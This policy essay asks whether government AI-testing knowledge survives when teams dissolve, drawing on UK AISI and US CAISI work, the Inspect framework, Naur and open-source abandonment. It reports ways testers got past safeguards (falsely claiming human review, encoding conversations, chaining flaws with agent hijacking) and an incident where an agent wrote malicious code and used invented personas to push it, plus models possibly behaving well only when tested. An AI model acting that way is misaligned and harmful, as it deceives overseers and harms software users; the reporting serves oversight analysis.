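Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but UK AISI saw the same model defeat a hardened network in every completed run. The findings may be compatible, since the two evaluators used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". The extra starting access in UK AISI's test may also have helped the model. People who worked on the tests could probably narrow down the explanation much faster than someone comparing the reports.

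Some of those people do not work for the government. The security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes UK AISI thanking the company for designing and building earlier ranges. If UK AISI closed, its successor might be able to hire SpecterOps.

### Have other teams repeated the tests?

The international network has run at least three joint exercises. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes before the network's first meeting, in San Francisco. The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025). Three members, including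 the EU's AI Office, ran the third exercise's cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

These exercises are only weak evidence that one institute could work from another's report, because the participants were in contact throughout. In the third exercise, Singapore ran most of the fraud and leakage tests itself and sent the other participants instructions for grading. When the participants translated the agents' tools into other languages, they had to discuss which parts of the code to change. They were more like the laser builders who could telephone a working laboratory than those who had only the published articles. A stricter trial would give a report to a competent team that could not contact its authors, then compare the results.

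Such a trial would need many repeated runs, because scores also vary by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a model that completed 11 of 15 tasks in one run and 13 in a second run with identical settings. Changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to four tasks. For about half of the Intercode puzzles in the joint exercise, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A successor who got a different score from the original team could therefore easily mistake chance for missing know-how, or the reverse.

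Testers can reduce this problem by reporting how many runs they did and how uncertain the result is. In the joint exercise, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of a Chinese model, includes a chart with 95 percent confidence intervals. Joint work also gives each office some protection if it loses its own experts, because people in the other office have seen how those experts work.

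An experienced team could probably get a similar score on an automated benchmark if it had the original tasks, software and settings. With only the report on a test like Zero Energy, the team would have to build a new network and could not be sure that the new test was equally hard.

### Is old testing knowledge worth keeping?

AI is improving so fast that a dissolved team's methods might soon be useless anyway. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It reports that, on mostly software tasks, the length of task that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

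Test content ages quickly. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but by November public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's best-known chart might soon be obsolete. UK AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay challenging for some time, but two models solved it the first time UK AISI used it. A successor team that inherited only old tasks would have little to help it find the limits of the newest models.

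Old tests can still be useful for comparing models. A model first completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simpler predecessor to Zero Energy, in April 2026, but the range remained useful for comparing weaker models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that UK AISI used it to estimate that open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets, which is much easier if a team has kept its earlier tests and settings.

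Judgement about testing probably stays useful for longer than the tests themselves. Testers had to check the environment for faults when they used the simple puzzles of the joint exercise, and again when they used Zero Energy, a far more difficult test. They will also still need to look for unintended solutions and ask whether a larger budget would have changed the result. Some judgement goes out of date, such as a sense of which prompts suit a particular model. Government AI testing is only a few years old, so nobody can yet know how useful today's experience will be in ten years.

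Rapid progress may even make experience more valuable. METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so human performance is becoming less useful as a standard for judging what models can do. Testers also have to replace their tests more often, and each new test could contain a mistake like the one in Zero Energy. A government could lose most of its old tasks without much harm, but when it built new ones, it would miss the people who knew what had gone wrong with the old ones.

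## Does testing software outlive the team that built it?

Testers often replace their tasks but run each new set on much of the same software. A closing office can hand over all of that software, because a copied program works as well as the original. Keeping it working is harder, because AI models change every few months, as do the systems testers use to reach them and the other programs the testing software relies on.

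### What a successor would inherit

The central program is the framework, which gives a model its tasks, connects it to tools and records what it does. A testing team also needs several other things, some of which do not come with the files.

| Part | What it is for | What a successor could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Running tests and keeping logs | All the code |
| Task sets | Giving models something to do | All the public ones |
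| Simulated networks | Letting models attempt attacks safely | The stored machines and settings, though someone has to get them running again |
| Graders | Deciding whether an answer is right | The code and written rules, but not an AI judge that its developer has withdrawn |
| Private questions | Testing models on material they have not seen | The files, if the successor has permission to hold them |
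| Accounts with AI developers | Reaching models, sometimes before release | Nothing, since the developers have to agree to new ones |
| Computing access | Running tests and hosting open-weight models | Set-up instructions, but not the machines or the budget |

Much of the work is in the infrastructure between these parts. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* introduces a guide to this infrastructure in five layers. Besides the framework, the layers cover containing untrusted code, auditing and paying for calls to developers' models, giving researchers a platform to work on, and hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. UK AISI says this infrastructure is "rarely documented" and that every serious testing team builds it from scratch. The guide links to the code that UK AISI has published, and UK AISI invites other organisations to copy the design.

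A successor with this guide would be much better off than one with only test reports. But UK AISI calls the guide a snapshot and plans to keep updating it, and those updates would stop if the office closed.

### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a "theory", rather than the code or documents. Programmers who have this theory can explain how the program corresponds to the part of the world it deals with, justify why each piece is the way it is, and see how best to change the program to meet a new need. Naur thought documents could never hold all of this, because a good change depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and no list of criteria could define such a resemblance.

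Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They had the annotated code, extensive design documents and the advice of the original group. Several times they proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, although it already had facilities for such extensions and the documents discussed these at length. The original group spotted the mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without this help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

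In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves. A dead program may run for years and produce useful results, and people notice only when they ask for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur wrote that rebuilding the theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", but that new programmers would almost always know something of the original team's thinking. Even then, he expected revival to be costly and advised throwing the code away and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

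A dead payroll program might go unnoticed until the tax rules changed. Dead testing software would be noticed much sooner, because it has to be changed for each generation of AI models. But Naur's evidence is a few cases from personal experience or colleagues' accounts. In the compiler case, capable programmers made serious mistakes despite having good documents, which doesn't prove that no document could have prevented them.

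### Abandoned projects

Open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, offers a broader test because the code stays public after its developers leave. For *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) started with the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They removed projects with short or incomplete histories and a few that were not really software, which left 1,932.

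The researchers estimated each project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. They did this by finding the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half the files. The group was one person in 57 percent of the projects and two people in another 25 percent.

All the core developers had left 315 of the projects, or 16 percent. Of these, 128 (41 percent) survived because at least one new core developer took over, and one was usually enough. In nearly two-thirds of the surviving projects this happened within a year, and in most of the rest it happened the year after. The surviving projects were typically about three years old when they lost their developers, compared with four for those that did not survive.

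Naur's claim looks too strong if it means that outsiders cannot take over a program. In 48 percent of the rescues, the new core developers included people who had contributed nothing before the old ones left. But some of them may have had help. Among the 33 rescuers who answered a survey by Avelino and colleagues, the most commonly mentioned advantage was friendly and active project owners or members. Some of the original developers may also have returned. *Myth* (2024), a paper on open-source communities, cites a study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35 to 55 percent chance of coming back.

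The study also counts a project as surviving if a new developer does a large share of the work, whether or not they understand the original design. Naur's compiler would have counted as surviving, even after ten years of bad additions. So 41 percent is probably an upper estimate of how often a new developer recovered the theory as well as the code.

More than half of the abandoned projects did not recover, although they were popular and their code was public. Publishing the code allows outsiders to rescue a project, but they also need a reason and the means to do so. Just over half of the rescuers who explained their motives said they were using the software themselves. The rescuers' most common difficulties were lack of time and lack of access to the project's main repository (the official copy of the code), sometimes because nobody was left to grant it.

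### Inspect

UK AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. Husain (2025) writes in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that JJ Allaire, founder of the software company RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical at the institute. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, which UK AISI names as the framework's joint developer in *Inspect*.

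Inspect has many users with a reason to maintain it if its original team were dissolved. According to UK AISI, the testing organisation Apollo Research dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to the project. Other governments and several large AI companies also use it. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page recorded 3.7 million downloads in 30 days in 2026, although that includes repeated downloads by automated systems.

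Inspect's contributors grew from just over 50 in 2024 to more than 240, but a few people have done most of the work. By late August 2025, 155 accounts had proposed 1,613 changes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*. Three accounts proposed 1,000 of them, and two of those three appear to belong to Allaire. Counting proposals is cruder than Avelino and colleagues' method, but it suggests that Inspect's truck factor was then about two, which is normal for a popular project.

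If the British government stopped funding Inspect, the framework would very probably continue. Its licence lets anyone copy and change it, Meridian employs people who know it well, and METR and Apollo would lose a great deal if it were poorly maintained. Outsiders have also learned the code while its developers were available to review their work. One grant-funded programmer reported on the funding site Manifund having 56 changes accepted into Inspect and its related packages in seven months.

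Inspect's add-ons are less likely than the general framework to outlast the team. UK AISI maintains several of its sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where a model can run code without doing damage outside, as well as a package for building cyber tests. Meridian, Hugging Face and others maintain different add-ons, including at least one alternative sandbox. A government that closed its testing team might therefore find that the general framework was still well maintained but the parts it needed for its most dangerous tests were out of date.

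Someone also has to hold the passwords to the accounts that publish the official copies. Inspect's repository belongs to a GitHub account named after Britain's Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government broke up in 2023, before Inspect's release. PyPI, the site from which most users download Python software, lists Inspect under Allaire's personal account. The outdated GitHub account name has evidently done no harm. If nobody held the passwords, users could start a separate copy, but they would have to agree on which one to trust.

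### When the money ran short

Inspect Evals, Inspect's companion library of ready-made tests, has already had a smaller version of this problem. UK AISI paid an outside organisation, Arcadia Impact, to manage the library. In autumn 2025 Arcadia asked for funding to grow from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but its new contract, worth £53,000 for three months, paid for only 1.2.

Arcadia asked private donors for $50,000. It said that without the money it would have to cut either its managers' time or its engineers', and that cutting engineers' time would nearly stop most code reviews and bug fixes. Arcadia had reason to make the danger sound serious, since it was asking for money, but the donors gave the full amount. Staff at the American testing office also used the library and had based their version of one cyber benchmark on its code, so a British budget decision could have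 affected American tests.

The appeal also explains why tests need maintenance even if nobody wants to change them: they rely on other people's software. When that software changes, a test may stop working, as some did when Hugging Face released a new version of one of its packages. Worse, a test may keep running but behave differently without anyone noticing, much as modern cleaning altered Fogbank. An office that stored its tests for two years and then ran them with up-to-date software could get different scores from the same model.

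By 2026 the Inspect Evals library had more than 120 sets of tests, and its maintainers could no longer guarantee quality and compatibility in a single package. The library's *About the Register* explains that since May 2026 authors have had to keep new tests in their own repositories, and the library lists where to find them. An update to one of these tests can no longer break another, but each now depends on its author staying interested in it.

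The library has survived so far. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, lists the London nonprofit Generality Labs as its maintainer. Arcadia's technical lead from autumn 2025 had previously worked as a research engineer at UK AISI for about a year and a half, so some of the institute's know-how had moved with the work.

### Tests that have to stay secret

Outsiders cannot rescue private tests in this way. Publishing questions about dangerous chemistry would let developers train models on them and could help someone misuse the answers. An office therefore has to share such questions only with a few trusted partners, so nobody else can find errors in them or notice that they have gone out of date.

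A successor in the same government may still receive the files for a secret test. It would need staff with permission to read them and a record of who else had seen them. Without that record, it could not rule out that a model scored well because it had learned the answers from a leak. Few people can vouch for a secret test, and most of them helped write it, so losing them does more damage than losing the people who wrote an open test. A contractor that helped write the questions might still employ some of these people.

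Governments may also keep their procedures secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing arrangements with AI companies, after reaching an agreement in September 2026 with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for information. Future officials may be able to read these documents, but outside testers cannot continue using the procedures if the government abandons them.

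### A testing service at NIST

A government can also try to make testing a permanent service that depends less on particular people. NIST announced such a service, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, separately from the US testing office. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task that uses it, and developers submit models. NIST tests the models in an isolated environment, so that developers cannot train on the data, and publishes the scores.

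NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, which suit this arrangement well. Models have to interpret images from experiments with quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons) in 641 trials, check variations in human genomes in 10,000, and recognise public safety incidents in 3,000. Each test has a written plan and a numerical measure of error, so new staff should be able to run it much as the old staff did.

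AITE's tests mostly measure how well models do useful work, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) called it a programme for analysing model safety. In each test, the model receives text and an image and returns text. Staff do not have to build a simulated company for the model to attack, or judge from a long transcript whether it performed as well as it could. AITE is therefore only limited evidence that a government could turn the riskier kinds of testing into a routine service.

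AITE is also at an early stage. NIST's road map (2026) lists three tests and results from a single model at launch. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests and fully automate the service, but has set no dates because progress depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

Until then, the service needs staff for several tasks. They choose which data to accept, based on how useful a test would be and how easy it would be to add. They have to work with each supplier to turn a specialist's problem into a fair test. They also have to make the tests harder as models improve, which NIST expects to do for all three of the first tests. The aim of the first phase is to practise working with outsiders, and the knowledge gained from that is largely transactional.

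The scores also need interpretation. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's performance on these tests may not carry over to new data and tasks. If the division lost its staff, the existing tests could probably keep producing scores for some time. The service might already be dead by Naur's definition, and its users would find out when they asked for a new test.

### Can AI explain inherited code?

Naur assumed that only people would read the old code. AI models can now read it too, and in METR's tests the best public models can complete some programming tasks that take people days. A model that can finish such tasks may not be able to explain someone else's design, but it can trace what an unfamiliar program does, run it, repair broken connections to other software and write the missing instructions. A new team should therefore get inherited software running much faster than it could have when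 Naur was writing.

The people who maintain Inspect's tests already use AI in this way. Inspect Evals includes quality checks that AI agents can run, and Generality Labs offers test authors a template with instructions for agents to automate part of the work. But someone still has to decide which changes are right, however quickly others can write them. The library's maintainers now accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance, and ask everyone else to report the problem and upload logs that demonstrate it.

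AI weakens part of Naur's example. The programmers who extended the compiler overlooked facilities that its documents discussed at length. An AI model that had read all the documents would be less likely to miss those facilities, but it would have more trouble with reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose a new team inherits a cyber test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The testers in the international exercise had checked that this was enough for their models, but another team might have chosen the same limit because it had run out of money, and the code would look identical in both cases.

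An AI agent could rerun the test at several limits to see whether the number matters now. It could not repeat the original comparison if the developer had withdrawn the old model. It could recover the settings that the team tried and rejected only if they remained in the code's version history or in stored logs. If asked why the team chose 2.5 million, it might give a plausible but wrong reason, and nobody from the old team would be there to correct it the way the compiler's original authors corrected their successors.

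AI also makes it easier to follow Naur's advice and write a new program instead. For a framework, that may often be the better choice, since users care mainly that it works. Rewriting a test is riskier because the new version, like a rebuilt version of Zero Energy, might be easier or harder than the original.

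## Do relationships with AI developers pass to successors?

A new testing team can download Inspect in minutes, but it has to ask a developer for access to a model that is not yet public. In the United States and Britain this testing is voluntary, so the developer can refuse. The team may inherit a signed agreement under which its office receives new models, but not the old staff's transactional knowledge, which is their skill in working and bargaining with other kinds of experts.

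For testers, a working relationship with an AI developer means knowing which engineer to call when a model stops responding, what to ask for besides the model, and how to report a flaw so that the company fixes it. When a company disputes a finding, testers also have to judge whether the objection has a technical basis or the company just doesn't want to deal with the problem.

### The American agreements

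The US testing office signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for the office to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The office planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

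On 5 May 2026 the office announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allowed testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies could take part.

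The partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the administration that made them, the office's original name and its first director. This is good evidence that a written agreement can pass to new management. It is weaker evidence that the agreement would work for a new team, because there was no gap after which newcomers had to restart the work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) cites two sources who said that the office had kept testing models as it had under President Biden.

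The May announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), a Reuters report published by ARY News, says the link first led to an error message and later to the office's own site. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. Deleting a web page does not end an agreement, and testing evidently continued. But if the department's internal records were also missing, a future team might have to ask the companies what each side had promised.

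### What the companies gave and gained

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Both accounts describe the developer's work with the American and British offices, which included giving testers much more than a model.

| What testers received | From | How it helped them |
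|---|---|---|
| Safeguards still in development | Both companies | They could find weaknesses before launch |
| Models with some or all safeguards removed | Both companies | They could work out an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to a protected one |
| Internal rules on harmful content | Both companies | They knew what the safeguards were supposed to block |
| Details of known weaknesses | Anthropic | They did not have to search blindly |
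| Live scores from classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content | Anthropic | They could see whether a change had improved an attack |
| The reasoning of the models that watch for misuse | OpenAI | They could find flaws in the monitoring faster |
| An exemption from account bans | OpenAI | They could keep attacking without losing access |

A new team could use this as a list of things to ask for, which would help because officials who have never attacked a safeguard might ask only for the model. But no list could have included everything in advance, because OpenAI also built special configurations in response to what UK AISI was finding.

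That work ran from May to August 2025, with meetings roughly once a week. UK AISI looked for ways to get biological information past OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI tried again. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to train its classifiers further. A tester who knows which kind of fix a problem needs can probably get it to the right people sooner.

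The US office's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf, shows how much the presentation of a finding can matter. The office found two security flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, but might have taken much longer if the office had reported only two apparently harmless flaws.

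Anthropic's testers found they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the content. They also found a way to encode harmful conversations. It worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

Both companies thought that long collaborations were more productive than single tests. Anthropic's work with outside teams began as consultations and grew into ongoing access, with daily communication at critical times. Anthropic reports that sustained work let these teams learn its systems well enough to find more complex vulnerabilities.

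The companies had an interest in making these partnerships look productive, but their accounts describe specific flaws and repairs, which are more persuasive than general praise. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including to tools and safeguard details that were not public. Neither company compared an experienced team with a new one, so the accounts do not show how much would be lost if the team changed.

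### Does only the British office get credit?

By July 2026 the American office seemed to be getting less recognition. Transformer reported that the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by the American office.

If that is right, it is a change from September 2025, when both companies credited both offices and OpenAI said the American office had discovered the two ChatGPT Agent flaws. The change may be because the American office's relationships had weakened. But UK AISI also had more than three times as many staff, by Transformer's count, and would be expected to find more. Some American testing also takes place on classified systems, and companies may be unable to publish the results.

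The American office may have kept testing these companies' models despite the lack of published findings. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names both offices among its outside evaluators, and Transformer itself reports that the American office appeared to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to withdraw it in June. The difference in credit is weak evidence that the office had lost its contacts, though it is a reason to ask what the office was finding.

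### When a company disagrees

A 2026 dispute shows why judging a company's explanation takes experience. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of UK AISI's cyber tests with internet access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. One agent wrote malicious code for a genuine open-source project, then posed as several invented people to press for its acceptance, but a person rejected the code.

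XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models might have been better at recognising tests, in which case they could still misbehave outside them. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80 percent of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30 percent with Mythos 5.1, but either explanation could produce that result.

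Both explanations are technically reasonable, though better training is the more convenient one for a developer. Testers who had worked with the company for years would have some idea what further evidence it could supply and whether its earlier explanations had held up. New testers could read the arguments on both sides but would have less basis for deciding how far to trust either. The Glasgow physicists were in a similar position with the sapphire measurements until they watched the Russians work.

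### Access that governments can stop

Even an experienced team with good contacts can lose access. UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, but in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, available only to selected American organisations, without first letting UK AISI test it. The British government said UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic, and Ticong found no public explanation for the change.

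Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, citing Politico. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

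In October the Trump administration reversed the request. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan was confident that British testers would get the latest models, but said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

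UK AISI had not been dissolved, and its testers presumably had the same contacts in October as in August. A government's political standing can therefore matter more than its testers' relationships for getting access to a model. Those relationships matter more once testers have the model and need the kinds of help that OpenAI and Anthropic described.

### What happens when a contact leaves

Nobody has measured the value of an AI company's trust in a particular tester, but economists have measured the value of personal connections in lobbying. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a US senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24 percent, and that the fall was immediate and long-lasting.

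The lobbyists knew as much about policy and the workings of the Senate after the senator left as before, so the fall in revenue mostly reflects the value of knowing one person. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes the research as saying that revenue also dropped sharply in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly. This makes it less likely that the fall came from other bad news that coincided with the departure, such as a party's loss of power. The economists' column *“Revolving door” lobbyists* (2010) puts the loss at $177,000 a year, using a slightly lower estimate of 20 percent.

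The lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which must have come from their other contacts and from what they knew. The same percentages would not apply to AI testers, because lobbyists sell access to powerful people, while a company has reason to listen to any tester who finds a serious flaw, even a stranger.

The study is a reminder that a connection can break when someone on either side leaves. If the engineer who handled UK AISI's reports left OpenAI, the institute's testers would need a new contact there, even if none of them had left. A testing team that stays together therefore still has to renew its contacts. When a government team is replaced, company staff who stayed can help the new team by explaining how its predecessor worked.

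### Britain's Vaccine Taskforce

The closest earlier case is the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team of experts that the British government formed in 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines. Kate Bingham, a life sciences investor, chaired it from May to December 2020, and her deputy, Clive Dix, then took over. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the government created the team because it lacked expertise in developing and manufacturing vaccines, as well as relationships with industry.

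The taskforce brought in people from outside government and helped Britain become the first country able to vaccinate people against Covid-19. On 1 October 2022 it became part of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), a much larger body.

The next month, Bingham told a House of Commons hearing that no expert leader was coordinating the work any more. If companies with new vaccines wanted to work with Britain, Bingham said, "I do not know who they talk to or where they go". The government had not signed a planned contract with the vaccine maker Moderna, and Bingham said signing it should not take six months. MPs wrote to the health minister to ask who was now coordinating work with industry, regulators and universities, according to Research Professional News.

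Jenny Harries, UKHSA's chief executive, told the same hearing that Bingham "may not be seeing everything that is happening". Harries said the agency was working with Moderna and other companies, and had set up a vaccine centre to give them a "front door". As an example of successful cooperation, Thomas Waite, a deputy chief medical officer, said Britain had bought an updated vaccine early enough to give it to 4.6 million people by the time France introduced a later version in early October.

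Waite's example is better evidence for the taskforce than for the merger, because officials planned and bought that vaccine in the spring and summer of 2022, before the taskforce moved to UKHSA. The taskforce's first two leaders, Bingham and Dix, had already left, so the team could evidently work with companies without them.

In January 2024, Dix gave MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a much bleaker account, describing "a complete demise of all the activities" that had made the taskforce work (*Emerging diseases and learnings from covid-19*, 2024). Dix said the staff of UKHSA's vaccine centre were very good at testing samples, but that none of them understood what the industry was doing. Research Professional News reported that Ian McCubbin, a former adviser to the taskforce, told the committee that "nobody in the industry is talking about" preparing to produce vaccines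 rapidly in another pandemic.

Dix also said that many manufacturers had left Britain because the government treated them badly in the taskforce's later days. The main example was Valneva, which had built extra capacity with the taskforce's help and could make 200 million doses. The government cancelled Valneva's contract before the final trial of its vaccine produced results. According to Dix, Valneva then lost a European contract it was about to sign and had to close the site.

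Bingham and Dix were defending their own work, and recommendations that the government had largely not followed. Andrew Pollard, who led the Oxford vaccine trials and appeared alongside Dix, did not think companies had given up on Britain. He said companies were asking British researchers to run more vaccine trials than the researchers had capacity for.

The testimony also doesn't show whether relationships with industry broke down because of lost knowledge or deliberate choices. The government ended its relationship with Valneva by cancelling a contract, which it could have done with the original team in place. Bingham first blamed officials' inexperience but came to suspect that the government had decided not to support the industry, which better handover notes would have done little to change.

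The Moderna contract eventually went ahead, but by 2024 Dix was complaining that this ten-year deal was all the government had to show. It seems a large company with a contract to negotiate could find someone to talk to after the merger, while smaller companies had more trouble. Their difficulties mattered because, according to Bingham, small and medium-sized companies discovered more than 70 percent of new drugs and vaccines.

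A new AI testing team would have an easier task in that respect because so few companies make the most advanced models. The US office has announced agreements with five. But the team would have less time, since a delay as long as the one over the Moderna contract could make it miss several new models.

### Could a fresh start be better?

Some of these relationships perhaps should end. Officials who work closely with an industry can come to share its view of what is reasonable, which political scientists call capture. Voluntary testing makes this more likely because a company can stop cooperating with testers it finds too critical. A tester who wants early access to the next model has some reason to word a finding gently or to accept a doubtful objection from the company.

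Staff also move between companies and government. In July 2026 the US office's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. A former insider knows whom to call and which objections to take seriously, but may also have absorbed the company's assumptions. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. OpenAI may want this because it respects the office's expertise, but its support isn't evidence that the office is a strict examiner.

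The lobbying study also supports this side of the argument. Lobbyists earned a lot of money from their connections to senators, which worried people concerned about fair policymaking, and those connections weakened when a senator left the Senate. Similarly, new testers who owed nothing to a company could reopen a question that their predecessors had let drop.

New testers would depend on the company to explain its systems, at least at first, and so might be easier to mislead. A government could reduce the risk of testers becoming too friendly with a company by moving a few at a time to other companies' models, or by having a second team review disputed findings. Either approach would keep people who remember the company's past explanations, whereas dissolving the whole team would remove them too.

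A law requiring companies to cooperate would make goodwill less important. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American arrangements were still voluntary in August 2026, when the White House finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Under such a law, a new team could demand a model on its first day. The law could also require the documents and unprotected versions that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily.

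The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a weakness in one such proposal, which would require an evaluation by the US office before release. The office could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the office had enough staff and tools to meet its deadlines. Without refusing any request, a company facing a newly hired team could hand over the model, answer only the questions it was asked, and wait for the deadline to pass.

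## What has the US government's AI testing office lost since 2025?

The American office's ability to meet such deadlines depends largely on who still works there, and outsiders can find out only part of that. Since February 2025 the office has changed its name twice and lost three directors. Other staff have left too, but the office still exists and was testing models in July 2026. No public study has measured how much knowledge it has lost. The available evidence comes from news reports, official web pages and the office's own publications.

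### The job cuts of early 2025

In early February 2025 Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, announced that she was leaving. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year. On 20 February, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. A day later, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) put the planned number at 497.

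The plan was to dismiss staff still on probation, which usually lasts a year in federal agencies. The institute was created only in late 2023, and Meyer reported that most of its staff were still on probation, so the dismissals would have removed most of the people who knew the work. In an established office, probationary staff are often the easiest to replace because experienced colleagues can train their successors.

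Other agencies had a similar problem. According to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), about a quarter of the federal job listings that asked for AI skills were posted in 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation when the cuts began.

The figure of 500 planned dismissals is for all of NIST and probably includes people who managed subsidies for semiconductor factories, although Frazier at one point refers to "500 AI experts". None of these three accounts gives the number dismissed from the institute itself. Brookings reports that the federal workforce shrank by about 250,000, but that figure covers the whole government and includes resignations.

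The institute published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025 and continued testing models in 2026, contrary to Meyer's view that it was "effectively done for".

### A new name and more work

When Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the center would stay within NIST. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the office was expected to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI, but continued to test models.

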